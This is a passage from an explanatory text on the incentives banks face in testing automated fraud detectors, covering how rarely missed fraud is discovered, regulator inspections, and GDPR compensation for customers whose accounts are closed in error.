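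Even making one party fully responsible works only if failures are discovered. If just one missed fraud in three is discovered, the firm's expected saving from the test falls to €100,000, which is less than the test costs. Regulators can partly make up for this by inspecting how firms test their detectors, without waiting for a fraud to emerge.

The incentive is weaker still when a bank closes an innocent customer's account, because the customer bears most of the loss. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules, but the café owner would first have to learn that an automated score was involved and then prove that the bank had broken those rules. If a bank had to compensate customers for every mistaken closure, even when it had followed the rules, it would have a stronger reason to give its analysts more than five minutes. It might also become too reluctant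 to close accounts used to launder money.
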